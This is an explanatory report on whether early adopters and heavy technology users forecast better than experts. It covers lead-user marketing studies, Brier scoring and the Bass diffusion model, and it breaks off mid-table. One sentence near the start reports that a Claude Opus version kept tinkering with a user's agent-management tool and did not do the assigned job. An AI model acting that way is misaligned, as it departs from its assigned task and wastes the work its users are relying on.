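# Do early adopters and heavy users predict where a technology is going better than experts do?

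## The people compared and the two meanings of "predict"

People who take up a technology before most others, or use it far more, tend to have strong views about where it is going. So do the researchers who study it, the engineers who build it and professional forecasters. Marketing scholars took up part of this question in the 1980s, when companies in fast-changing industries wanted to know which customers could show them what the rest of the market would need later. In the 2010s the US intelligence community paid for large contests that scored forecasts of world events, which let researchers compare different kinds of forecasters. Artificial intelligence has since brought the question to a much wider public, because some people now work with AI all day while others barely use it.

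A programmer who runs AI agents all day and a scholar of AI could easily give different answers about what the technology will do next year, and it isn't obvious whose would be better. (An agent is a program in which a language model works through a long task by itself, writing and running code as it goes.) Steve Yegge is one such programmer. Yegge (2026), in *The Shape of Things to Come*, explains how to keep coding agents busy on large problems overnight, and bills the essay as "a field report from 12 months in the future". Yegge knows things people learn only by using the technology. For example, Gas Town, an earlier system of Yegge's for managing agents, worked very well with one version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus but failed with the next, which kept tinkering with Gas Town instead of doing the job. The scholar may never have left an agent running overnight, but knows how researchers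 build tests for AI systems, how long earlier technologies took to spread, and how wrong some earlier predictions about AI were.

The difference between these meanings matters to governments, schools and firms, which have to prepare for AI based on some picture of what it will be like in a few years. If heavy users already do what most people will do in three years, an education ministry can learn a lot by studying how programmers work today, without asking them for predictions. If heavy users are better forecasters, the ministry should ask them and give their answers more weight than the professors'. A ministry that confuses the two may adopt an enthusiast's timetable when it only has evidence about the direction AI is taking.

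### Six overlapping groups

The best-known terms come from the study of diffusion, the spread of a technology through a population over time. In *Diffusion and Adoption of Innovations*, Rogers sorts people into five categories by how early they adopt an innovation. As Mahajan, Muller and Srivastava (1990) explain in *Determination of Adopter Categories by Using Innovation Diffusion Models*, he assumes that adoption times follow a normal distribution and divides it at fixed distances from the average adoption time, which determines the percentage of people in each category.

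| Category | Share of adopters | When they adopt | Rogers's sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | More than two standard deviations before the average | Venturesome, technically able, with money to absorb a loss |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | One to two standard deviations before | Well connected locally; others ask them for advice |
| Early majority | 34% | Up to one standard deviation before | Sociable, seldom opinion leaders |
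| Late majority | 34% | Up to one standard deviation after | Sceptical; they adopt under pressure from peers |
| Laggards | 16% | More than one standard deviation after | Local in outlook, often nearly isolated |

The Open University, in *Adopter categorisation*, warns that Rogers uses "innovators" to mean the very first people to adopt, while most people use the word for those who bring a new product to market. Mahajan and colleagues object that Rogers gives no reason why innovators should be 2.5% for every product, and that many products don't follow a bell curve. They use each product's own adoption curve to set the boundaries between groups. By their formulas, everyone ahead of the early majority makes up about 12% of eventual buyers for black-and-white televisions and about 20% for electric refrigerators, compared with Rogers's 16% for both.

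"Early" has no natural cut-off, and the more useful sense of "early adopter" is the everyday one, someone who takes up a new technology sooner than most, for whatever reason. This includes the people Rogers calls innovators. An early adopter of one technology may not be an early adopter of the next, since people can fall into different categories for different innovations, as the University of Wisconsin Extension notes. A surgeon might be the first in the region to operate with a robot but the last to bank online.

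A heavy user uses a technology far more often or more intensively than the typical user, whenever they began. How much use counts as heavy depends on who the typical user is. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 16% of US employees used AI at work daily in August 2026, and 32% used it at least a few times a week, which is Gallup's threshold for a frequent user. In the technology sector the daily share was 44%, so daily use would stand out in most offices but is fairly ordinary at a software company. Someone who signed up for ChatGPT in its first week in 2022 and has only occasionally asked it for recipes since is an early adopter but not a heavy user. Someone can also be a heavy user without being an early adopter. In Kalzumeus' *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026), a programmer who recently began managing teams of coding agents claims to be "constitutionally not an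 early adopter".

"Lead user" is a narrower term, and people often use it loosely. von Hippel (1988), in *Predicting the Source of Innovation*, defines lead users as those who face a need months or years before most of the market and who stand to gain a great deal from a solution. A manufacturer with a pressing need today for a process that many manufacturers will need in two years fits the definition. A hobbyist who buys every gadget on release day for fun is an early adopter but probably not a lead user. A lead user may not have adopted anything, because nobody sells what they need yet.

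A practitioner does the work that a technology or policy affects. Court interpreters, for example, are practitioners with respect to machine translation, even if they refuse to use it. A domain expert has recognised research or technical knowledge of a subject. A computer scientist who publishes on language models is a domain expert, even without having written down a checkable prediction.

Superforecasters, by contrast, are chosen solely for an accurate record of checked predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Good Judgment Project, a university team in contests that the intelligence community funded, gave the label to the top 2% of its forecasters at the end of each year. Superforecasters don't need subject knowledge. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* mentions Elaine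 Rich, a pharmacist who made forecasts as a hobby.

One person can belong to several of these groups, which complicates comparing users with experts. Yegge is a heavy user of coding agents, a practitioner of the work they affect, and a builder of tools for them, which comes close to domain expertise. If he forecasts well, the cause could be his hours of use or his decades of programming. Separating the two would require comparing him with programmers who know as much but use AI less.

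### What people do and what they say will happen

Kalzumeus quotes with approval the line "You can see the future first in San Francisco", which has two meanings. It may mean that people elsewhere will later do what people in San Francisco do now. This report calls the general version the indicator claim, that what early or heavy users do shows what others will do later. The line may also mean that people in San Francisco can tell you what is coming. The corresponding accuracy claim is that the forecasts early or heavy users state are closer to the outcome than those of experts. Researchers can test the indicator claim by recording behaviour and waiting to see whether the rest of the population follows. To test the accuracy claim, they need written forecasts from both groups on the same questions.

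People's behaviour can show where a technology is going even when their forecasts are wrong, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose an accountant in 2026 has AI draft every tax memo and predicts that half the profession will work this way within a year, but it takes five. The accountant's behaviour was a good sign of how others would come to work, though the forecast was four years early. Now suppose an amateur radio enthusiast talks to strangers across an ocean every night and correctly predicts that hardly anyone else will ever want to. Anyone who took the enthusiast's behaviour as a sign of what others would do would have been misled.

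The marketing research on lead users relies only on the indicator claim, as von Hippel explicitly says. In his account, lead users are "as constrained to the familiar" as everyone else when they try to imagine new products, but they are already familiar with conditions that most people will encounter later. They supply data about a need, which the researcher uses to make the forecast.

Essays by heavy AI users usually mix indicators and forecasts without distinguishing them. A reader can take Yegge's description of agents working through the night as an indicator. In the same essay, Yegge forecasts that harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and steers it, will soon each be custom-made for a single application. The overnight agents are not much evidence for that forecast.

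Early and heavy users are not a random sample of the population, which weakens the indicator claim in a way that more data from the same people won't fix. Rogers describes the very first adopters as having more money, more technical skill and more tolerance of uncertainty than others, and any of these could explain why the technology suits them. Statisticians call this a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people or cases observed differ systematically from those one wants to know about.

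### Capability, use and misuse

The question "what will AI do next year?" is also too vague to have one answer. It could be about capability, such as whether an agent will be able to keep a small company's accounts for a month without a serious error. It could be about use, such as how many people will have AI do their accounts and which other jobs they will give it. Or it could be about misuse, such as how many frauds with cloned voices the police will record.

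The same person can be well placed to answer one of these questions and badly placed to answer the others. A programmer who runs agents all day sees first-hand what they can do, at least in programming. Whether hospital administrators will use agents depends on budgets, regulations and managers, which the programmer learns little about from that work. The University of Wisconsin Extension also points out that people adapt a technology to their own needs, so what the majority ends up with may differ in kind from what the early adopters had. The people with direct experience of misuse are the offenders, who seldom publish. A fraud investigator who has never run an agent probably knows more about misuse than most heavy users do.

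### Scoring a forecast

Most predictions by heavy users can't be scored as worded. In *What I believe about the future of software development*, Ball (2026) listed several on a blog in September 2026 to put them on record. One is that the craft of writing code will disappear, but Ball sets no date. Ball also allows that some people still make shoes by hand, so it is hard to say how much hand-written code would have to survive for the prediction to fail. In *Nobody here writes code by hand any more*, Sapunov (2026) recalls arguing in 2017 that AI would come for programmers, and reports that it happened, "give or take a few years". Sapunov was right about the direction when few others were, but a few years either way is a wide margin for someone who was choosing a degree.

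Vague words cause the same trouble. Mellers and colleagues cite the Bay of Pigs, the failed US-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. The US joint chiefs of staff thought the plan had roughly a 30% chance of success but wrote that it had "a fair chance", which President Kennedy allegedly took to mean better odds.

With a probability, a deadline and a clear yes-or-no outcome, scoring is simple. The usual tool is the Brier score, which Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed for weather forecasts. Write *p* for the stated probability and *o* for the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The penalty on one question is (*p* − *o*)², and the score is the average penalty over all questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is as bad as possible, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the penalties for "yes"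 and for "no", so it runs from 0 to 2 and comes out twice as large. Some studies still use it.)

Here are two invented forecasters, A and B, on five events that might happen within a year. Only the first one does.

| Event | Happened? | A's forecast | A's penalty | B's forecast | B's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 40% | 0.36 |
| 2 | No | 70% | 0.49 | 30% | 0.09 |
| 3 | No | 60% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.04 |
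| 4 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 5 | No | 10% | 0.01 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Average | | | **0.182** | | **0.102** |

B has the better score. People will remember A, though, because A predicted the event that happened and B thought it less likely than not. The score also counts events 2 and 3, which A expected but which never happened.

The error is squared so that forecasters can expect the lowest penalty when they report the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect an average penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

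Over many questions, one can also check calibration, which is whether events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* works through a made-up set of 64 forecasts with an overall score of 0.199. Of the 12 events given a 75% chance, 9 happened, exactly matching the forecast. Of the 8 given no chance, 2 happened. Calibration isn't enough by itself. Thirty of the 64 events happened, so someone who answered 47% every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated without separating likely events from unlikely ones. That person would have scored worse, at 0.249. The forecaster in the example did better by making that separation, which statisticians call resolution.

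Answering 47% every time is a baseline forecast, a mechanical rule that a human forecaster ought to beat. In the example of A and B, if about one in ten events of this kind had happened within the year in the past, a rule that gives every event a 10% chance would score 0.17. B comfortably beats this rule, but A, who looked prescient about the first event, does slightly worse than it.

The usual baselines for technology forecasts are "no change" and "the trend continues", and with AI the choice between them matters a lot. When a technology is improving fast, a person who always predicts rapid growth will often be right, but so will a forecast that simply extrapolates the trend. For the share of US employees who use AI daily in August 2027, the no-change forecast is 16%, Gallup's figure for 2026. A heavy user's forecast has to be more accurate than both that figure and a line through Gallup's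 earlier readings before any of its accuracy can be credited to the user's experience with AI.

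## Lead users: people who meet a need before the market does

The most careful case for the indicator claim comes from marketing research. Asking customers what they want works well enough when next year's product resembles this year's. When a product is really new, most customers have no experience to draw on, so their answers are of little use. In *Lead Users*, Eric von Hippel (1986) proposed that companies in fast-changing fields should study lead users instead.

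According to the lead-user argument, familiarity with existing products keeps ordinary users from imagining or judging very different ones. But some users already face conditions that will become widespread, and users who stand to gain a lot from a solution will try to make one themselves. On this view, a company can learn what the wider market will want by studying these users' needs and whatever they have built.

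### Checking the argument

The evidence about familiarity comes mostly from laboratory puzzles. In a 1942 experiment that von Hippel cites, Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water using jars of different sizes. One group first solved five puzzles that all needed the same roundabout formula. When they then got puzzles with a shortcut, 81% still used the roundabout method, while nobody in a group without the practice did. Duncker found in 1945 that people who had just seen a paper clip holding papers together were less likely to think of bending it into a hook.

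Duncker had only 14 subjects, though two replications, with 25 and 57 people, found the same effect. Solving a puzzle is also very different from judging a product. However, a later finding supports von Hippel's case. The mental block weakens as time passes since the person last used the object in the usual way, and someone who works with a product every day never has that time away from it.

Standard market research doesn't help people think beyond existing products. If a researcher asks people how the cameras on sale differ, they will name features those cameras already have. Before Edwin Land invented the Polaroid camera, such a comparison could not have brought up instant developing. But von Hippel applies this only to fast-moving fields. He thinks typical users are good judges of new cars and steels, which usually differ little from the old ones.

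Von Hippel points to how slowly innovations spread as evidence that some users meet future conditions early. The economist Edwin Mansfield followed 12 innovations through the coal, steel, brewing and railway industries. In three quarters of the cases, more than 20 years passed before all the major firms had adopted them, so at almost any time some firms were far ahead of others. But Mansfield chose innovations that had turned out to be important. His list leaves out equipment that a few firms took up early and everyone else ignored, and the firms that bought it must also have looked ahead of their time.

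Lead users are defined as people whose needs will later become general in the market. Read strictly, this means that someone whose needs never spread was not a lead user, so it is true by definition that lead users' needs show where the market is going. The definition makes it easy to overlook whether anyone can identify these people beforehand, which is what matters for prediction.

The remaining idea is that people who expect to gain more from a solution will put more work into finding one. Franke, von Hippel and Schreier, in *Finding commercially attractive user innovations*, tested this on kite surfers, some of whom had modified their own equipment. Those who expected a high benefit were more likely to have innovated, as were those ahead of the trend. Being ahead of the trend also predicted how commercially attractive the innovations were. This is a good reason to define lead users by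 both their expected benefit and their position ahead of a trend, since a kite surfer with only a strong personal need may well build something that nobody else wants.

### The first trial: software for circuit boards

In *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products* (1986), Urban and von Hippel turned the argument into a four-step method and tried it on software for designing printed circuit boards. Researchers identify a trend, find users who are ahead on it and would gain much from a solution, develop a product concept with them, and test the concept on ordinary users.

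To find the trend, they phoned managers and asked which engineer the group turned to with difficult problems, then talked to those engineers. From these conversations they identified density as the trend, meaning the number of components and connections that fit on a board of a given size. Denser boards are cheaper, smaller and faster. Past data also showed that density had been rising for years. So the researchers predicted denser boards from what expert users told them and from a trend anyone could extrapolate, before they had identified any lead users.

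They then looked for people who were ahead on density and had much to gain from better software. They contacted about 178 qualified people, drawn at random from an engineering association's members and a large supplier's customer list, and 136 returned a questionnaire. A cluster analysis, which groups respondents with similar answers, separated 38 who fitted the description of lead users from the other 98.

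| | Lead users (38) | Others (98) |
|---|---|---|
| Had built their own design system | 87% | 1% |
| Average layers per board | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Average line width (thousandths of an inch) | 11 | 15 |
| Used surface-mounted components | 87% | 56% |
| Satisfaction with products on sale (out of 7) | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Average year of first using design software | 1973 | 1980 |

Suppliers had told the researchers that few users would write their own software, because it was expensive and needed expertise. The researchers discovered that about a quarter of the firms had done it, and one had spent more than 25 person-years on the job. The contrast between 87% and 1% isn't independent proof that lead users innovate more, because the researchers had counted building one's own system as a sign of expected benefit and used it to form the groups. It separated the groups better than any other variable. The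 grouping was also fairly loose, since the two clusters accounted for only 24% of the variation in the answers.

For the third step, experts from five lead-user firms near MIT, including Bell Labs and Raytheon, met to specify the best system that anyone could build with existing technology. To keep the specification realistic, the researchers allowed only features that at least one firm already had working. The system the group specified could design boards with up to 20 layers, simulate their electrical and thermal behavior, and link to the machines that made them.

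Finally, Urban and von Hippel sent a second questionnaire to the other 173 people from the survey and got 71 usable replies. The questionnaire described three systems, one page each, labelled only J, K and L and all priced at $150,000. One was the lead users' concept and one was the best product on the market. The third was a system that one lead user had built in-house to design curved boards, which fit into awkward spaces such as telephone handsets. Most firms had no use for curved boards, so this description was included to identify respondents who would favor anything new. Respondents ranked the three along with the system they already used.

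| First choice | All replies (71) | Lead users (17) | Others (43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead users' concept | 78.6% | 92.3% | 80.5% |
| System they already used | 9.8% | 7.7% | 11.1% |
| Curved-board system | 6.5% | 0% | 5.6% |
| Best product on the market | 4.9% | 0% | 2.8% |

The overall figure can be lower than those in the last two columns because those columns cover only 60 of the 71 replies. Respondents preferred the concept to the best product on the market, even when the concept cost twice as much. Lead users and other respondents gave similar weight to qualities such as power and how well a system worked with other equipment.

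These results support the indicator claim, since ordinary users wanted what the lead users had worked out for themselves. But the concept had some unfair advantages. It combined the best features of several private systems, existed only on paper, and had the same price as a commercial product. Urban and von Hippel also acknowledge that they didn't have a group of ordinary users develop a rival concept. Five average firms with the same brief might have produced something nearly as popular. I would guess not, given how little in-house software such firms had, but the study didn't test this.

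It is also a little odd to use ordinary users as judges, because if familiarity stops them from seeing the value of new things, their opinions of those things shouldn't count for much. Urban and von Hippel discuss the case where lead users love a concept and others don't, and suggest some clues to whether the others will come to like it once their needs change or it will only ever suit lead users. For example, if ordinary users with more expertise like the concept better than those with less, it probably has wider potential. But the two cases can look much alike at the time of the survey, so a company deciding whether to invest has to guess.

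### Pipe hangers and 3M

Inventive users are easy to find in high-technology firms with their own software teams. *Developing New Product Concepts Via the Lead User Method* (Herstatt and von Hippel, 1991) describes a trial in a low-technology field, the steel supports that attach pipes to walls and ceilings. Hilti, a Liechtenstein maker of construction equipment, ran the project. Most of the users were fitters with eight years of general schooling and two or three years of vocational training.

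Experts again identified the trends: layout engineers who plan pipe networks, university researchers and municipal building officials. They expected demand for hangers that fitters could put together without instructions, because installers' education was declining in many countries. They also expected demand for quick interlocking fasteners, as safety rules tightened, and for lighter materials that wouldn't corrode. Interviewers then spoke to 74 people at firms that installed hangers. Of these, 27 (36%) had designed, built and installed hangers of their own, and 22 qualified as lead users.

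Twelve lead users came to a three-day workshop. Two others, who had both patented their own designs, refused. Most of the twelve turned down the fee of about $150 because they thought taking part was reward enough. They worked with two of the expert layout engineers and five Hilti employees, and by the end the group had a single design with preliminary drawings.

Hilti showed the design to 12 routine users, and 10 preferred it to anything on the market. Nine of the 10 said they would buy it and estimated they would pay 20% more for it. The project took 9 months and cost $51,000, against 16 months and $100,000 for a conventional project that Hilti considered comparable.

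Twelve judges is very few, and they may have been kinder than strangers, because Hilti picked firms with which it had a long, close relationship so that they would keep the design secret. The savings come from a comparison with one earlier project, and Herstatt and von Hippel call that comparison anecdotal. Engineers and users also worked on the design together, so the fitters' contribution can't be separated from the experts'. The trial does show that lead users exist outside high technology, and that they can be tradespeople without any research background.

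The most impressive figure for the lead-user method comes from the American manufacturer 3M. Lilien, Morrison, Searls, Sonnack and von Hippel compared the company's lead-user projects with its other projects in a 2002 article. 3M estimated that ideas from lead-user groups were worth $146 million, eight times the forecast for ideas from its traditional groups, according to Vernette and Hamdi-Kidar's *Lead-Users vs. Emergent Nature Consumers for Marketing Co-Creation* (2014).

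The $146 million was 3M's own projection, made before the products had a sales record. Yamashiro and Akimoto (2016), in *Reviewing the Usefulness of Lead User Method*, consider the comparison unreliable because it uses subjective, personal measures of performance. Two of the people doing the measuring had also helped develop the method. Von Hippel invented it, and Sonnack, a 3M scientist, helped turn the search for lead users into an industrial process. Even scrupulous people tend to be optimistic about projects they believe in. Sales figures for both sets of products several years later would be much better evidence that the lead users' needs had spread.

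### Innovations that began with users

Other research starts with successful products and traces who developed them. Studies from the 1970s cited by Urban and von Hippel found that users had developed 82% of the commercialised scientific instruments in one sample and 63% of the innovations in equipment for making semiconductors and electronic assemblies. *Democratizing Innovation* (von Hippel, 2005) adds oil refining, chemical processes and sports equipment to the fields where users developed many of the important innovations.

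These shares show that users invent products as well as buy them, contrary to the common assumption that manufacturers do the inventing. They are much weaker evidence of whether a given user's invention will catch on, because the samples include only products that reached the market, or only the most important ones. The samples leave out, for example, an instrument that a physicist built for one experiment and never used again.

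To forecast from what users are doing today, someone needs to know how often users' ideas succeed, and the 82% doesn't measure that. Suppose, taking the 82% at face value, that users developed 82 out of 100 successful instruments and manufacturers developed 18. If users tried 8,200 modifications and manufacturers tried 36 new designs, then 1 in 100 of the users' ideas succeeded, compared with 1 in 2 of the manufacturers'. I made up the numbers of attempts, and the true ones may be far more favorable to users.

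The curved-board system is a rare recorded case of a user innovation that most others didn't want. A firm with advanced needs had built it, and it solved a real problem, but only 6.5% of respondents put it first, and none of the lead users did. An observer who visited only that firm might have expected curved circuit boards to become the standard.

### Specialists or imaginative people?

Each lead user is ahead in a particular field. Hoffman, Kopalle and Novak (2010) argued that companies should instead look for a general talent they called "emergent nature", the ability to imagine how a rough idea could develop into something mainstream customers would want. People who have it are open to new ideas, combine intuitive with analytical thinking, and don't need to know the product. In studies of home delivery and oral care, mainstream consumers found these people's concepts more appealing and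 useful than those of lead users, typical consumers or people who like to buy new things.

*"Typical" Consumers Need Not Apply*, a Tuck School of Business article about Kopalle's work there, describes one of these experiments. More than 1,000 adults from an online panel answered personality questions, and the researchers sorted them into four groups. The groups used an online bulletin board to improve a product that its developer had abandoned because a small trial with typical consumers had suggested the market was too small. Participants then rated the six resulting concepts on 15 attributes, and the concept from the group high in emergent nature scored significantly higher.

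Hamdi-Kidar, Keinz and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Lead Users to Emergent-nature Consumers as Sources of Innovation*, found, contrary to earlier work, that lead users produced more commercially promising concepts than emergent-nature consumers or average users. This held in both a pilot and the main study. In the pilot, which repeated the earlier work, participants in an online contest developed service ideas together, and a crowd of consumers judged them. In the main study, people submitted product ideas individually, and industry experts judged them. Hamdi-Kidar (2024), in *L'innovation par les consommateurs lors des phases de prototypage*, compared video game prototypes from four kinds of consumer, and those with lead-user traits again made the most commercially attractive ones.

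Part of the disagreement may be about what the questionnaires measure. Vernette and Hamdi-Kidar surveyed 456 French video-game players, using separate questionnaires for emergent nature, lead use of video games, and lead use of products in general. Emergent nature and general lead use shared 95% of their variance, so those two questionnaires measured practically the same thing, whereas emergent nature and lead use of video games shared only 27%. This suggests the two camps disagree about whether it's better to be ahead in one field or inclined to be ahead in all of them.

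I think the answer may depend on the product. Everyone has years of experience with toothbrushes, so imagination might matter more there than special conditions of use. That would fit von Hippel's own view that typical users do well in slow-moving fields. But the pipe-hanger trial worked in a slow-moving field too, so this can't be the whole explanation. Hamdi-Kidar worked on all the replies to Hoffman and colleagues, and Vernette on two, so an independent team running both questionnaires across several products would add more than another study from either side.

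All of these researchers measured how much people liked an idea. None of the experiments shows that either group could predict which products would sell. How well lead users judge other people's new products is a separate question.

### Finding lead users and measuring them

Lead users are hard to identify beforehand, partly because they are rare. *Searching for Lead User Innovations*, a chapter of von Hippel's 2005 book, recommends "pyramiding", which means asking someone with a strong interest in a subject to name a person who knows more, then asking that person the same thing, and so on. Pyramiding often finds good informants much more efficiently than mass surveys do. In *Quick identification of lead user innovations via semantic analysis of web postings* (2019), a team of one or two people used software to analyse the meaning of online posts and found a sample of commercially valuable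 user innovations within a week.

Most academic studies use questionnaires, but the questions differ from study to study. *Measuring Lead Userness* (Paulus, Jordanow and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 studies that measured lead users. Four properly covered only one half of the definition. Others added traits such as expertise or influence over other people's choices. Two studies of "lead users" can therefore describe rather different people.

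Survey questions can misidentify lead users. In the video-game survey, respondents rated how far they agreed that they had expectations about the use of video games long before others, and that the market had eventually met needs they had long felt. These ratings rely on memory, so someone who wrongly remembers being ahead will score high. Paulus and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people have limited ability to judge whether they are at the leading edge. They designed a 30-item scale that asks about more specific things, such as modifications a person made before similar products were available.

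They tried the scale in three online idea contests, for smartphones, e-bikes and refrigerators, with about 100 entrants each. For each product, they took the concepts of the 10 entrants with the highest lead-user scores and the 10 with the lowest. Then 300 other people each saw one concept per product and said how much they would pay for it.

| Product | Concepts from highest scorers | Concepts from lowest scorers | Difference |
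|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone | €621 | €508 | 22% |
| E-bike | €1,852 | €1,406 | 32% |
| Refrigerator | €928 | €750 | 24% |

The result held up across three different products, which supports the scale. But the comparison is between the highest and lowest scorers. The lowest scorers averaged between 1.07 and 1.29 on a scale that starts at 1, so they rejected nearly every statement and may not have cared about the product. The prices were also hypothetical, and unlike the circuit-board study, the contest did not require every feature to already work somewhere. One high scorer proposed a phone that would recharge itself from body heat, which most people would pay extra for whether or not anyone can make it.

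Paulus and colleagues treat being a lead user as temporary and specific to a problem, so a company that found excellent lead users five years ago would need to look again. Like von Hippel, they attribute the appeal of lead users' concepts to needs that other people come to share, and not necessarily to skill at prediction.

### How soon, and how many

To plan production, a company needs to know when the wider market will share a need and how many customers will pay to meet it. In the circuit-board and pipe-hanger studies, nobody asked the lead users either question. The closest thing to a sales forecast comes from the circuit-board survey, in which respondents gave an average chance of 51.7% that they would buy the lead users' system at $150,000 and 37.7% at $200,000. But these figures describe only the respondents' own intentions. Lead users were also somewhat less likely than others to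 switch to any of the new systems, so they may not be a company's best customers. Urban and von Hippel suspected that lead users were less likely to switch partly because they were happy with the software they had built.

In the circuit-board study, lead users had started using design software in 1973 on average, and the others in 1980. That seven-year gap is how long one earlier technology took to get from one group to the other. The study gives no reason to think that the need for very dense boards would spread at the same speed, so the gap doesn't justify predicting that whatever lead users needed in 1985 would be ordinary by 1992.

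A lead user's particular solution may not last long. A single model update broke Gas Town, Yegge's tool for managing many AI agents. Gas Town was still a useful sign that programmers would need ways to manage many agents, but a forecast of its own sales would have been in doubt within one model release.

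## Early adoption as a signal of later adoption

The lead-user studies did not establish how soon a need will spread or how many people will come to share it. Forecasters usually try to estimate both from early sales. They count a new product's buyers so far, assume that the rest of the market will follow a certain pattern, and use that pattern to project later adoption. This extends the indicator claim from lead users to all early buyers.

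### The Bass model

The best-known pattern comes from a model that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, in which people adopt a product either because of outside information, such as advertising, or because others already have it. The coefficient of innovation, *p*, measures how readily people adopt independently of others. The coefficient of imitation, *q*, measures how strongly existing owners draw in new ones.

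Let *F*(*t*) be the share of all eventual buyers who have bought by time *t*. Someone who hasn't bought yet does so at a rate of *p* + *qF*(*t*). At launch nobody owns the product, so only *p* matters. As more people buy, imitation gets stronger, but there are also fewer people left to persuade. Starting from zero owners, this gives

*F*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*)) / (1 + (*q*/*p*)e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*))

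If *q* is larger than *p*, sales rise to a peak at time ln(*q*/*p*)/(*p*+*q*) and then fall. The number of owners at time *t* is *F*(*t*) multiplied by the number of people who will ever buy.

Suppose *p* is 0.03 per year and *q* is 0.30. After one year, e^(−0.33) is 0.719, so the share is (1 − 0.719) / (1 + 10 × 0.719), or 3.4%. The peak comes after ln(10)/0.33 = 7.0 years. Here is the same product with stronger imitation:

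| | *q* = 0.30 | *q* = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Bought by end of year 1 | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Bought by end of year 2 | 7.8% | 9.6% |
| Bought by end of year 5 | 27.7% | 42.7% |
| Sales peak after | 7.0 years | 5.3 years |

First-year adoption is almost the same in both columns because there were still very few owners for others to imitate. If imitation turned out to be stronger, a company that planned its factories for a peak in year seven would be more than a year and a half late for the actual peak.

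In practice, forecasters are worse off, because these percentages are shares of an eventual market whose size nobody knows yet. A company knows it has sold 34,000 units, but not that this is 3.4% of the eventual market. The next table compares a market of one million people with a market of ten million where people are a tenth as likely to buy on their own initiative. In both, *q* is 0.30.

| Total buyers by end of | Market of 1 million, *p* = 0.03 | Market of 10 million, *p* = 0.003 |
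|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 34,300 | 34,900 |
| Year 2 | 78,300 | 81,800 |
| Year 3 | 133,300 | 144,600 |
| Year 5 | 276,600 | 339,500 |
| Year 10 | 703,600 | 1,632,000 |

After two years, total sales in the two markets differ by about 4%, a gap that a price cut or strong Christmas sales could easily produce. Sales peak after 7 years in the smaller market and after about 15 in the larger one.

The model also cannot represent a product that fails. *F*(*t*) always rises to 100% of the eventual market, so the curve only describes how a product spreads if it does spread. Fitting the curve to early sales therefore assumes that the product will spread.

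### How badly early forecasts miss

Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* that, in a market of *N* people, no unbiased method (one that is right on average) can reliably estimate *N* from early sales until there have been roughly *N*^(2/3) purchases. For a million people, that is on the order of 10,000 purchases. If a product spreads almost entirely by imitation, reaching that number takes about two-thirds of the time to peak sales.

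With *p* at 0.03 the limit hardly matters, since the 10,000th purchase in a market of a million would come within about four months. But the proof makes the forecaster's task easier by assuming that sales follow the model exactly and that the forecaster already knows how strong imitation is and how fast sales began. Baek and colleagues cite earlier studies in which estimates of market size still varied widely halfway through diffusion.

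They also tested the theory on real data, using counts of Amazon reviews as a stand-in for sales, and records of patients with flu-like illness, because epidemics follow closely related equations. Two-thirds of the way to the peak of a flu season, about half the forecasts of the peak's height were off by more than 50%. When the peak arrived, around 40% were still that far off. When the researchers gave the model the right population size, almost 90% of the forecasts were within 50% by the two-thirds mark. The rate of spread was fairly easy to estimate from early cases, and almost all the difficulty came from not knowing how many people the illness would eventually reach.

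Forecasters therefore have to get information about size from other sources. Baek and colleagues estimated the size of Covid-19 outbreaks using regions that had already passed their peak, which worked much better than fitting each region's early cases alone. Marketers similarly use older products. To forecast subscriptions to satellite television from 1994 to 1999, Bass and colleagues had managers judge whether the service would spread more like colour television in the 1960s or cable television in the 1980s.

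Choosing the right older product to base a forecast on is difficult. Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014), in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*, describe an experiment in which they matched new electronics products to earlier ones on 13 features, such as whether a product was portable and how many days an average person would have to work to afford it. They found only weak evidence that the matched products gave better forecasts than products picked at random. Averaging several products did help, but using more than five added little. Changing the diffusion model isn't a general remedy either. Gentry (2003), in *Forecasting Consumer Adoption of Technological Innovation*, compared several of these models on eight consumer electronics products, including personal computers and video recorders, and reports that researchers agree no single model is best for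 every situation.

Sales of new products often don't follow a smooth curve. According to Goodwin and colleagues, sales of really new consumer durables take off after an average of ten years. Bass advised against using his model until adoption had reached 1–3% of its peak level. After four years of poor sales, a company may not be able to tell from the numbers whether its product has failed or is still in the normal period before takeoff.

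Some products may spread with little or no imitation. *Measuring Contagion in the Diffusion of Consumer Packaged Goods* analysed household purchases of 67 new products and found that standard models detected no imitation. A more elaborate model, which let imitation vary by place and time, detected it in 33 to 40 of them. For the others, there is little reason to think that early buyers prompted later purchases.

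### Customers whose purchases predict failure

*Harbingers of Failure* (Anderson, Lin and colleagues, 2015) found that when certain customers buy a new product, it is more likely to fail. Most sales forecasts treat every early buyer alike, so these customers' purchases raise the product's predicted sales.

The data came from a large American convenience store chain. The researchers had loyalty-card records for about 128,000 customers from November 2003 to November 2005, and weekly sales from 111 stores until 2009. They counted a product as a success if the stores still sold it three years after its introduction. Of 8,809 new products, 40% succeeded, although all had passed the retailer's own market tests.

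They first took about 5,000 products introduced before July 2004 and calculated what share of each customer's purchases of these products were flops. They used these shares to sort the roughly 29,400 customers who had bought at least two of the products into four groups. Then they took nearly 3,000 products introduced over the following year and tested whether each group's purchases in a product's first 15 weeks predicted whether it would survive.

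| Share of earlier purchases that flopped | Share of classified customers | Change in a new product's chance of success for each extra sale to the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | 28% | +1.1 percentage points |
| 25–50% | 16% | +0.2 (not significant) |
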